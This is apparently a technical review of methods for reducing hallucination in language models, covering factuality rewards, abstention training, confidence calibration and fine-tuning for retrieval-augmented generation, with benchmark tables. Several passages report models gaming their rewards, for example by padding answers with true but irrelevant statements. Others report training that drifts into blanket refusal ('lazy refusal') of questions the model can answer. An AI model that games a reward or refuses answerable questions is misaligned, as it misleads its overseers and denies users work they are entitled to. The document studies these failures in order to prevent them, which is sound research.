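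### A reward for containing no errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues reward an answer for containing no errors instead of for containing the right answer. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 selects real user requests whose answers contain checkable facts.
2. For each request, a web search collects up to ten relevant pages before training starts. The researchers discard requests with fewer than three pages.
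3. During training, the model writes eight answers to each request. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the passages and the whole answer. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.
5. GRPO makes the rewarded answers more probable, with a KL penalty on drift.

The checking model is instructed not to treat omissions as errors, and to count a claim missing from the passages as correct unless they contradict it. "I don't know" therefore earns the full reward, and only the KL penalty discourages the model being trained from giving that answer to every question.

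With this penalty, the ideal result is the starting model with its answers reweighted by reward. All error-free answers have the same reward, so their proportions relative to each other stay the same, while answers with errors nearly vanish when β is small. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 65% of the time, and abstains 5% of the time. With the errors gone, it answers correctly 30/35 = 86% of the time and abstains 14% of the time. If it had been right only 1% of the time and wrong 94%, it would abstain 83% of the time. Chen and colleagues also show theoretically that the reward lowers the probability of answers with errors and preserves the distribution of the rest.

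The same reasoning explains why answers get shorter. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims has a 4% chance of being free of errors, and one with 10 claims has a 35% chance. Removing the answers with errors therefore removes most of the long ones.

If the reward is the share of claims that are correct, a model can also raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements, which dilute its errors. An answer with one error in ten claims scores 90%, and adding ten truisms raises that to 95%, while the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0. Chen and colleagues tried several intermediate rewards, including one with a pass mark of 50% on the graded score, one based on the share of claims that the documents don't contradict, and one based on a 0-to-10 rating by the same checking model. In each case, the model learned to raise its reward in a way that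 made its answers worse.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

The table compares Chen and colleagues' reward with the alternatives they tested. For long answers, which are biographies and descriptions of other real subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong. For short answers to questions from PopQA and the science test GPQA, it is the share of all questions answered wrongly.

| Training | Long answers | Short answers | Average of ten general benchmarks |
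|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| RL, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| RL, graded factuality (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| RL, all-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

SFT, DPO and the graded RL run all scored answers by the share of claims that documents support. SFT trained the model on the best of eight of its own answers, and DPO trained it on pairs of its own answers that differed most in accuracy. Both used answers collected once, before training, and even the best contained errors. RL scored new answers throughout training and removed more than twice as many errors from long answers as DPO did. Part of that gap may come from length, because Chen and colleagues restricted DPO to pairs of similar length, while the model could shorten its answers freely under RL.

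Switching from the graded reward to the all-or-nothing one added 3.1 points on long answers and 14.7 on short ones. The gain was probably larger on short answers because "I don't know" contains no claim that a document could support, so the graded reward does little to encourage that answer.

On PopQA, the trained model attempted 44.8% of the questions and got 40.2% of those attempts right, up from 22.3% before training. Over all questions, it gave right answers to 18.0% and wrong answers to 26.8%. Training reduced errors by 44.4 and right answers by 2.4 per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about 5% as much as a right answer. On GPQA, it reduced errors by 21.7 and right answers by about 4.6 per 100 questions, which raises that threshold to about 20%.

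The model still guesses too much for many purposes, since about 60% of its PopQA attempts were wrong. With a penalty of one point per error, it scores −8.8 per 100 questions, up from −50.8 before training but still below the 0 it would get by never answering.

### How well the other abilities survive

The benchmark average rose from 61.6 to 62.2, but a four-point gain on BBH, a reasoning test, accounts for two thirds of the rise, and instruction following fell by 2.0 points on IFEval. The rise therefore isn't evidence that the training improved general ability. The 4-billion-weight model's average fell slightly, from 58.7 to 58.2, while its hallucination rate on long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%. Both results are consistent with little or no loss of general ability, as one might expect from RL, which tends to cause less forgetting than SFT.

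The stopping rule, however, favoured that result, because Chen and colleagues applied their 10% limit on losses to the same ten benchmarks they report. The result therefore shows that a developer who monitors these abilities can remove many hallucinations before losing much, but not that training could continue indefinitely without loss. The rule also affects the comparison between rewards. The graded run stopped after 1,000 steps to limit the damage, while the others typically ran for about 2,000. The graded reward did more harm despite the shorter run, but it also had less time to reduce hallucination.

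The strength of the KL penalty, β, also affects answer quality. In one comparison, β = 0.003 preserved quality, but at β = 0.001 the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that earned the reward easily, and its AlpacaEval score fell. The main 8-billion-weight run used 0.001 without this problem, so a setting that works for one model may not work for another.

A stricter version of the reward caused clear losses in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*. Their all-or-nothing reward required support for every factual sentence, so a true statement that the evidence didn't cover counted as a failure. They also wrote a checklist for each question, with the points that a full answer should cover, and tested whether rewarding coverage would help. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

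| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Wins in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 37.6% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 29.2% |

The fall in coverage from 45.9% to 33.4% exaggerates the harm. About 70% of it comes from closed-book biographies, where coverage fell sharply under every reward, including the one that rewarded only coverage. On the other three tests, average coverage fell from about 48% to 43%. The halving of creative-writing wins is stronger evidence of harm, and the same reward also cut coverage by more than a third in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

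Only the combined reward, which gives 50% of its weight to full support, 40% to coverage and 10% to relevance, improved both support and creative writing over the original in both models. On Qwen3-4B, its gain in support was less than a third of the strict reward's. Rewarding support therefore conflicts with informativeness, and how much depends on whether the reward counts a missing source as an error and whether it penalizes omissions.

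Chen and colleagues' reward was less successful when Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *Only Say What You Know*. They used a score that combines the share of claims that are correct with the number of correct claims. With Chen and colleagues' reward, the score barely changed for Qwen3-8B (65.63 to 65.76) and fell for Qwen3-4B (60.60 to 59.73), although it rose for Llama 3.1 8B (61.51 to 68.10). If the number of correct claims had stayed level while most false ones disappeared, as Chen and colleagues found for biographies, the Qwen scores should have risen clearly. The two teams used different tests, and differences in training may also have contributed, so it's too early to treat Chen and colleagues' gains as typical.

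Luo and colleagues' own method keeps uncertain ideas in the reasoning but out of the answer. Software checks each step of the model's reasoning, and the model learns to label steps as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable ones. After a further round of training under a stronger model, Qwen3-8B scored 70.63. Training models to abstain outright had cut the score to 30.24, because an answer with thirty claims usually contains some worth keeping, and abstaining discards them all.

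### How a model learns to refuse everything

For short questions, many developers use a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common choice of λ = 1 sets this threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. However, the model may not follow the threshold even after training.

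When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with this reward, abstention rose rapidly at first and accuracy fell. With a batch size of 64, the model ended up abstaining on every question. Early in training, most groups of sampled answers that include an abstention otherwise contain only wrong answers. Abstaining then scores above the group average, so training on these groups makes abstention more likely. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the group gives GRPO no training signal. Abstaining also takes less work than finding an answer, and *To Answer or to Abstain* describes a resulting bias towards "lazy refusal" in models that search.

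Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain mathematically why the KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ their starting value, and q the chance that its answer is right. Training pushes v by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p) × [ (1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀) ].

The terms (1 + λ)q − λ come from the reward, and β(v − v₀) comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model stops answering, the KL penalty that should bring it back therefore weakens along with the reward term that made it stop.

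This does harm mainly because one set of weights handles all the questions, so pressure to abstain on hard ones also lowers the probability of answering easy ones. If each question had its own v, the model would still learn to answer the questions it knows. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and that λ = 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, for an average reward of 0.225. Answering everything gives −1.475, and refusing everything gives 0. The reward therefore rises steadily as a model drifts from answering everything to refusing everything, and a developer could mistake this for progress.

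Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right, so it hadn't forgotten the facts. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones.

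A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten training steps. It recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but this was a single run. The researchers built the mixtures so that answering everything would lose points on average. They also let the model abstain only at the first token, so refusals written in free text may behave differently. Other studies have used the three-level reward without collapse, which Che and colleagues attribute partly to training data on which answering everything may not have lost points.

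When a model abstains on almost everything, GRPO also removes the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. A typical group of eight then contains at most one attempt, and that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 so that the model answers only when it is 90% sure therefore trains it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the intended penalty, but it doesn't prevent the collapse.

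### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

Gao and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining according to whether the model seems to know the answer. Their method, KARL, samples a group of answers to each question. If at least one is right, KARL treats the question as known, and right answers earn 1 while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

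Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new reward and half use the correct-only reward. The correct-only reward gives abstentions no advantage over errors, so the model can improve its recall before it learns caution. In the second, all questions use the new reward. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right / abstained / wrong |
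|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 6.0% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 32.5% / 44.5% |
| Correct-only reward | 56.3% / 0% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 0% / 63.0% |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% / 53.6% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 83.0% / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 40.6% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 49.5% / 24.2% |

Compared with no training, KARL increased right answers and reduced wrong ones in both models. Whether it beats the other rewards depends on the penalty for an error. For Llama, KARL gives the best score when the penalty is between about 0.5 and 1.5 points. The correct-only reward does better below that range, and the three-level reward does better above it. For Qwen, the range is about 0.3 to 0.75. With a one-point penalty, the three-level reward gives Qwen 6.8 points per 100 questions and KARL gives it only 2.1, even though KARL is far ahead on Gao and colleagues' own reliability score.

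Mixing rewards in the first stage was essential. When Gao and colleagues used the correct-only reward alone in that stage, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention. RL can reward only what the model still writes, so a model can get stuck always answering or always refusing.

KARL also lowered reasoning scores less than the three-level reward did. Llama's accuracy on BBH fell from 64.3% to 62.5% with KARL and to 53.4% with the three-level reward, which made the model abstain on 28.1% of the questions. Some of the larger drop is probably due to abstention rather than lost ability, but the researchers don't report a test with abstention forbidden.

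A weakness of KARL is that it counts a question as known after one lucky guess. A model with a 10% chance of being right will get at least one of eight answers right 57% of the time, and KARL then penalises it for abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong. *TIAR* instead bases the reward for abstaining on the success rate, giving 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This strengthens the signal on very easy and very hard questions, but the break-even point is still a 50% chance of being right.

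A simpler option is to adjust the fixed reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward can considerably reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues avoid the collapse by not letting the model abstain during training. It answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

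α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is lowest on average when c equals the true chance of being right, so the model gains by reporting its confidence honestly. After training, the software shows an answer only if c is above a threshold.

The weight α on the correctness term has to be greater than 1. Without that term, a model could raise its reward by getting worse at hard questions and admitting it. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 on average, while one with a 10% chance earns 0.91. With the correctness term included at α = 2, the averages are 1.39 and 1.11, so the answer more likely to be right earns more.

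On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy. A developer can change the threshold without retraining.

In these experiments, a small added component estimated confidence by reading the model's internal state. Che and colleagues haven't tested confidence that the model expresses in words, and they limit their claims to answers that a program can grade. A single confidence value would also be too coarse for a long answer, because the software would have to show or withhold all the answer's claims together.

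## Fine-tuning a model that also retrieves

Many developers who use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also fine-tune the model that reads the documents, because without this training it may follow an irrelevant passage, leave out citations, ignore the required format or answer when the documents are insufficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using retrieval to supply the facts and fine-tuning to teach the model to use them well.

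Fine-tuning a model that also retrieves can make it forget, a risk that retrieval alone avoids. In one experiment, fine-tuning cut a model's instruction-following score by more than a third. Training on the subject matter can also make a model less accurate when it is given the right document than when it is given none.

### Practising with irrelevant documents

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary RAG to taking an open-book exam without studying. Its method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), trains the model to answer questions using supplied documents. Each training example contains a question, a document with the answer, four distractor documents without it, and a worked answer that quotes the relevant sentences. For a question about where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, the worked answer quotes one sentence linking the family to the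 Oberoi Group and another placing the group's head office in Delhi.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on linked questions from HotpotQA and on writing calls to two software libraries.

| Method | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, with retrieval | 0.0% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no retrieval | 6.4% | 61.1% | 86.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with retrieval | 4.4% | 42.6% | 60.3% |
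| RAFT, with retrieval | 35.3% | 74.0% | 86.9% |

Giving documents to a model that had been fine-tuned without them lowered its accuracy by 18 points on Hugging Face and 26 on TensorFlow Hub. RAFT removed this loss. These results probably overstate how much RAFT improved reading, though, because Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor scores of the model that wasn't fine-tuned to answers in the wrong style.

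RAFT doesn't teach a model to decline when the retrieved documents lack the answer. Some training examples leave out the document with the answer but still require that answer, which pushes the model to memorise it. As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, the target answer doesn't change when the document is missing, so the model also practises quoting text it can't see. A developer who wants the model to decline should replace those targets with a statement that the documents don't contain the answer. The best share of examples that kept the document ranged from 40% to 100% across question sets. Zhang and colleagues didn't test for forgetting.

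### The loss of instruction following

*SelfAug* measures what a model loses in this kind of training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of questions with retrieved documents. CRAG gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one, and the table shows the average as a percentage. The last column shows the results for LoRA combined with the researchers' remedy, also called SelfAug.

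| Test | Untouched | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with SelfAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | −13.1 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 71.9 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| MATH | 69.6 | 53.8 | 65.6 | 69.5 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 74.2 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| OmniEval, financial documents | 66.1 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 57.3 |

General knowledge hardly changed, but instruction following fell by 27 points with full fine-tuning and 23 with LoRA. The model also got much worse at answering questions from financial documents, so it had adapted to CRAG without getting better at using documents in general. The CRAG score doesn't show how much of the gain came from right answers and how much from abstaining.

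The researchers link the loss of instruction following to a shift in the model's output probabilities. Over ten passes with LoRA, the KL divergence from the original model rose while instruction following fell. Adding a penalty on the divergence made both changes smaller. This is stronger evidence of a connection than the correlation alone, since longer training could have caused both changes.

Longer inputs made the forgetting worse. After LoRA training with about 2,000 tokens of context per example, the model scored 58.2 on IFEval, compared with 50.3 after training with 8,000. Using a larger model didn't prevent the loss. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters fell from 83.7 to 52.9. But Llama 3 8B lost only 5 points on the same data, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

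A high learning rate may explain part of LoRA's loss, because the CRAG runs used 5 × 10⁻⁴. It is less likely to explain the loss from full fine-tuning, which used 1 × 10⁻⁵. One of the retuned runs by Joshi and colleagues used that same rate and showed no average loss.

### Holding the predictions on the input in place

While a model reads a prompt, it predicts each next token of the instructions, documents and question. Ordinary fine-tuning ignores these predictions and trains only on the answer. SelfAug runs a frozen copy of the original model over the same prompt and penalises the model in training for predicting differently:

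loss = −log π(y | x) + α × KL(model in training ‖ original model).

The first term covers the answer y, and the KL divergence covers only the tokens of the input x. Suppose a retrieved passage contains the words "a hotel company with its head office in", and the original model gives "Delhi" a probability of 0.6 as the next word. SelfAug penalizes changes to that probability but leaves the model free to learn a new format for its answers. The researchers argue that a penalty on the answer would interfere with learning the task. The method needs no extra data, and the retrieved documents probably help by supplying plenty of ordinary text on which to keep the model's predictions close to the original's.

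With LoRA, SelfAug recovered 13 of the 23 points lost on IFEval and slightly raised the CRAG score. Two alternatives preserved less of the new skill. Mixing in general requests that the model had generated and answered itself brought IFEval to 58.0 but lowered the CRAG score to 6.2. Constraining the direction of the weight changes brought IFEval to 63.8 but lowered the CRAG score to 2.4. Penalising changes inside the model's layers, instead of in its predictions, hardly helped.

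The researchers recommend an α of 0.3 to 0.5. They appear to report the best of five runs, so the two-point gain on CRAG could be luck, but the IFEval gain is too large to dismiss as luck. SelfAug recovered only 10 of the 31 points that the 72-billion-weight model lost. It also requires an extra pass through the original model for every example, which takes a lot of computation when inputs exceed about 32,000 tokens.

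Switching a LoRA adapter off protects requests that need no documents, but it doesn't help with requests that combine documents and detailed instructions.

### When the right document makes answers worse

Training a model on the contents of a field can make it worse at using documents about that field. *ChipLingo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on more than 200,000 pages about chip-design software and tested it after each stage.

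| Training so far | No documents | Right documents | Irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Text from the field | 48.2% | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| The same, then SFT | 52.1% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| The same, then practice with retrieval | 59.7% | 64.8% | 57.4% |

Before training, the right documents raised the model's accuracy by 7.3 points. After training on text from the field, they lowered it by 5.5 points, almost exactly as much as irrelevant documents did. This suggests that the model had largely stopped using the documents' content and that the extra text only distracted it. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the model relied too much on its own knowledge. Ovadia and colleagues found a milder effect, in which retrieval still helped a model after continued pretraining, but less than it helped the original model.

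The final stage trained the model on each question with relevant documents, with irrelevant ones, and with only half of the relevant ones. After this stage, relevant documents helped the model answer again. As in RAFT, the model had to give the full answer every time, so this stage didn't teach it to decline either. The company tested its own model on its own benchmark, which it had not yet released.

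The model also lost some general knowledge during training. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its score fell from 36.6 to 28.7 when Li and colleagues trained all the weights, and to 33.8 when they froze the lower layers. Freezing those layers lowered the score on the chip-design questions by only 1.3 points. LoRA did worse than freezing on both tests.

In *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) taught Mistral 7B the contents of two technical books published after its knowledge cutoff. They separated questions by whether retrieval had succeeded. The table shows results for the first book, with retrieval on throughout. The last column is the change in the average score on four general benchmarks.

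| Training | Right when search found the chapter | Right when search missed it | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 56.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.8% | 79.5% | −5.7 |
| RAFT | 87.6% | 78.4% | −5.4 |
| PA-RAG | 96.1% | 89.8% | −1.2 |

When the search succeeded, both ordinary fine-tuning and RAFT made the model worse than it was without fine-tuning. Their benefit came from memorised facts that the model could use when the search failed. On the second book, RAFT improved answers after a successful search from 72.5% to 78.5%, but ordinary fine-tuning again made them worse.

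Bhushan and colleagues trace part of the problem to RAFT's training data, where each question appears either only with its document or only without it, so the model may learn to rely on documents for some subjects and on memory for others. To test this, they trained a model with irrelevant passages for every question on chapters 1 to 3 and relevant passages for every question on chapters 4 and 5. The model then made poor use of relevant passages about the early chapters, and it recalled less about the later chapters when the search failed.

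Their own method, PA-RAG, uses several wordings of each answer and randomly pairs each with relevant or irrelevant passages. It also includes general requests answered by the original model. Without those requests, the drop in general benchmark scores grew from 1.2 to 3.1 points. The test questions came from the same generated set as the training questions, which favours every trained model over the original.

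### Retrieval alone, training alone and both

Combining retrieval and training often works better than either alone, but most of the improvement usually comes from retrieval. Dige and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 500 decisions of the Ontario Superior Court and tested it on 100 later decisions, scoring its answers from 0 to 1 for agreement with a reference answer.

| System | Score on later decisions |
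|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.291 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.356 |
| Untouched, with retrieval | 0.524 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 0.580 |
| Both, with a fine-tuned search model | 0.552 |

Retrieval raised the model's score without fine-tuning by 0.233. Fine-tuning then added 0.056, but this gain is uncertain because both scores have standard deviations of at least 0.02. Fine-tuning can't have supplied the facts of cases decided later, so any real gain probably came from familiarity with legal language or the expected form of answer. Training the embedding model, which turns text into numbers for the search, lowered the combined system's score.

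Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, found even less reason to combine the methods. They asked four models questions about BMW car manuals. For both Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion weights, they detected no difference in accuracy between retrieval alone and retrieval with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did shorten the larger model's average answer from 88 tokens to 22.

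They also estimate what a failed answer costs. If users don't retry after a failure, their formula becomes

cost per question = G + V + H × (1 − S),

where G is the cost of running the system, V the cost of checking its answer, H the cost of having a person answer instead, and S the success rate. They set H at $1, so each percentage point of accuracy saves one cent per question. If fine-tuning costs $3,000 and adds two points, it pays for itself after 150,000 questions. If it adds nothing measurable, as with the Llama models, only shorter answers or a better format could justify it.

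Fine-tuning can work better than retrieval when the task is more than looking up facts. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) compares the methods on predicting how an environment will change. Fine-tuning beat retrieval with only minor exceptions, and combining the two worked best.

### Search agents that learn to abstain

A search agent decides what to look up, reads the results and searches again if necessary. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning (RL) with a correct-only reward, which encourages guessing when the search fails. *To Answer or to Abstain* compares several ways to prevent this guessing, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a Wikipedia search tool and three sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table shows averages across the three sets.

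| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without refusals | 53.0% | 0% | 47.0% |
| SFT with 10% refusals | 52.5% | 10.9% | 36.6% |
| SFT, then RL with no reward for refusing | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| SFT, then RL with a fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| SFT, then RL with an adaptive reward | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| RL alone, fixed reward of 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
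| RL alone, adaptive reward | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |

Raising the share of refusals in the SFT data from 10% to 30% left the agent's refusal rate between 10.7% and 13.1%, so a developer can't easily control abstention this way, which the researchers treat as a failure. Still, for every 100 questions, the 10% mixture removed about ten errors and lost only half a right answer, which is a good result for such a simple change.

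In RL without prior SFT, even a reward of 0.05 for refusing made the agent refuse almost everything, an extreme case of the collapse described in the previous section. An agent that SFT had already taught to search didn't collapse, even with much larger rewards for refusing.

The adaptive method sets a different reward for each question. The researchers first estimate p, the chance that an agent trained without abstention gets the question right. The starting reward for refusing is

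1 − p^γ,

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, answering has the higher expected reward when p is above 50%. At γ = 0.2, the setting in the table, that point falls to about 25%. If p is 30%, for example, refusing earns 0.21 and answering earns 0.30 on average. During training, the software lowers the reward if the agent refuses more often than these estimates predict, and raises it if the agent refuses less often.

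After SFT, the adaptive reward led to 15.7 fewer errors per 100 questions than RL with no reward for refusing, but also 2.3 fewer right answers. It gave about four more right answers than the fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same number of errors. This advantage disappeared at more cautious settings. With a one-point penalty for errors, the adaptive reward at γ = 1 scored 29.9 per 100 questions and a fixed reward of 0.6 scored 29.7.

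The results behind the average also differ widely between question sets. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the adaptive agent abstained on only 13.7% of questions and answered 46.8% wrongly. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it abstained on 34.1% and lost about eight right answers per 100 questions. The researchers removed the KL penalty from RL and reported no general benchmarks, so the effect on the agent's other abilities is unknown.

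### What to add first and what to check

No study has compared different orders for adding these components, but it makes sense to begin with changes that need few resources and are easy to reverse. The developer should save a copy of the model before each training step and go back to it if the checks fail.

1. Build retrieval around the untouched model. Ask the same questions with no documents, the right documents, irrelevant documents and incomplete documents. If most errors occur because the search missed the answer, improve the search before training the model.
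2. If the model misuses good documents, fine-tune it at a low learning rate on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. Include cases where the right response is to decline. Repeat the four tests, then check instruction following, open-ended writing and documents from another field.
3. If those abilities have fallen, retrain from the saved copy with the SelfAug penalty or with general requests that the original model has answered. Check that the model has still learned to use documents properly.
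4. Train facts into the weights only if they are stable and the search keeps missing them. Afterwards, the right documents should still raise accuracy above the closed-book level. Retest known facts from outside the field as well.
5. Use RL to adjust abstention once the model can search competently. Count right, wrong and abstaining answers separately for each type of question, and rerun the general benchmarks.
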